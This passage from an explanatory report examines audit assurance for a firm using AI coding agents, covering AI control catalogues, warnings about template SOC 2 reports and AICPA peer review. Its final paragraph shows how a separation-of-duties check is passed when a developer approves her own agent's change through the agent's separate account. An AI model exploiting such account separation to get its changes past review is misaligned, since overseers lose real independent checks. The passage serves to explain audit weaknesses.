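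Two catalogues deal more directly with individual controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in 2025. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays, versions of its general catalogue of security controls adapted to single agents and to groups of agents. Larkfield could compare its own controls with either, but the comparison would not give a dental practice the independent opinion that a SOC 2 report contains.

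### SOC 2 reports from a template

*The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, in the Journal of Accountancy, emphasises that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. It is one accounting firm's opinion, and its reliability depends on how carefully the firm carried out the examination, which can vary. The journal, which the AICPA publishes, warned about this for much of 2026.

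The Journal of Accountancy describes dozens of software vendors that promise SOC 2 reports within weeks or even hours. Most are not accounting firms, so they refer clients to firms that sign the reports, sometimes in very large numbers. Terry O'Brien, a director at the assessment firm Schellman, told the journal that any five reports from such a source can be identical apart from the client's logo. The people quoted work for firms that compete with these providers on price. The vendors say their tools make examinations cheaper and more efficient, and the journal accepts that drawing evidence directly from a client's systems is better than collecting dozens of screenshots.

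The AICPA has since acted on the concern through peer review, in which another accountant inspects the work of firms that perform such examinations. In Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA's Tim Kindem explains that reviewers should compare several of a firm's SOC 2 reports, often about five, when they see signs of risk such as implausibly short timelines. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are identical because the firm did not adapt them to each client, the work does not meet professional standards. From 1 June 2026, AICPA staff planned to contact reviewers before each review of a firm with SOC 2 clients.

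When a company uses coding agents, a template audit procedure can miss the fault found in the worked test. The standard procedure checks that each merged change was approved from a different account than the one that made it. Mira's approval of her own agent's change passes because the agent has its own account, so the report records no exceptions. A dental practice that receives Larkfield's report can look at how the auditor described the test: whether the list of changes included those made directly in production, how many changes the auditor examined, and whether the auditor compared people or accounts.
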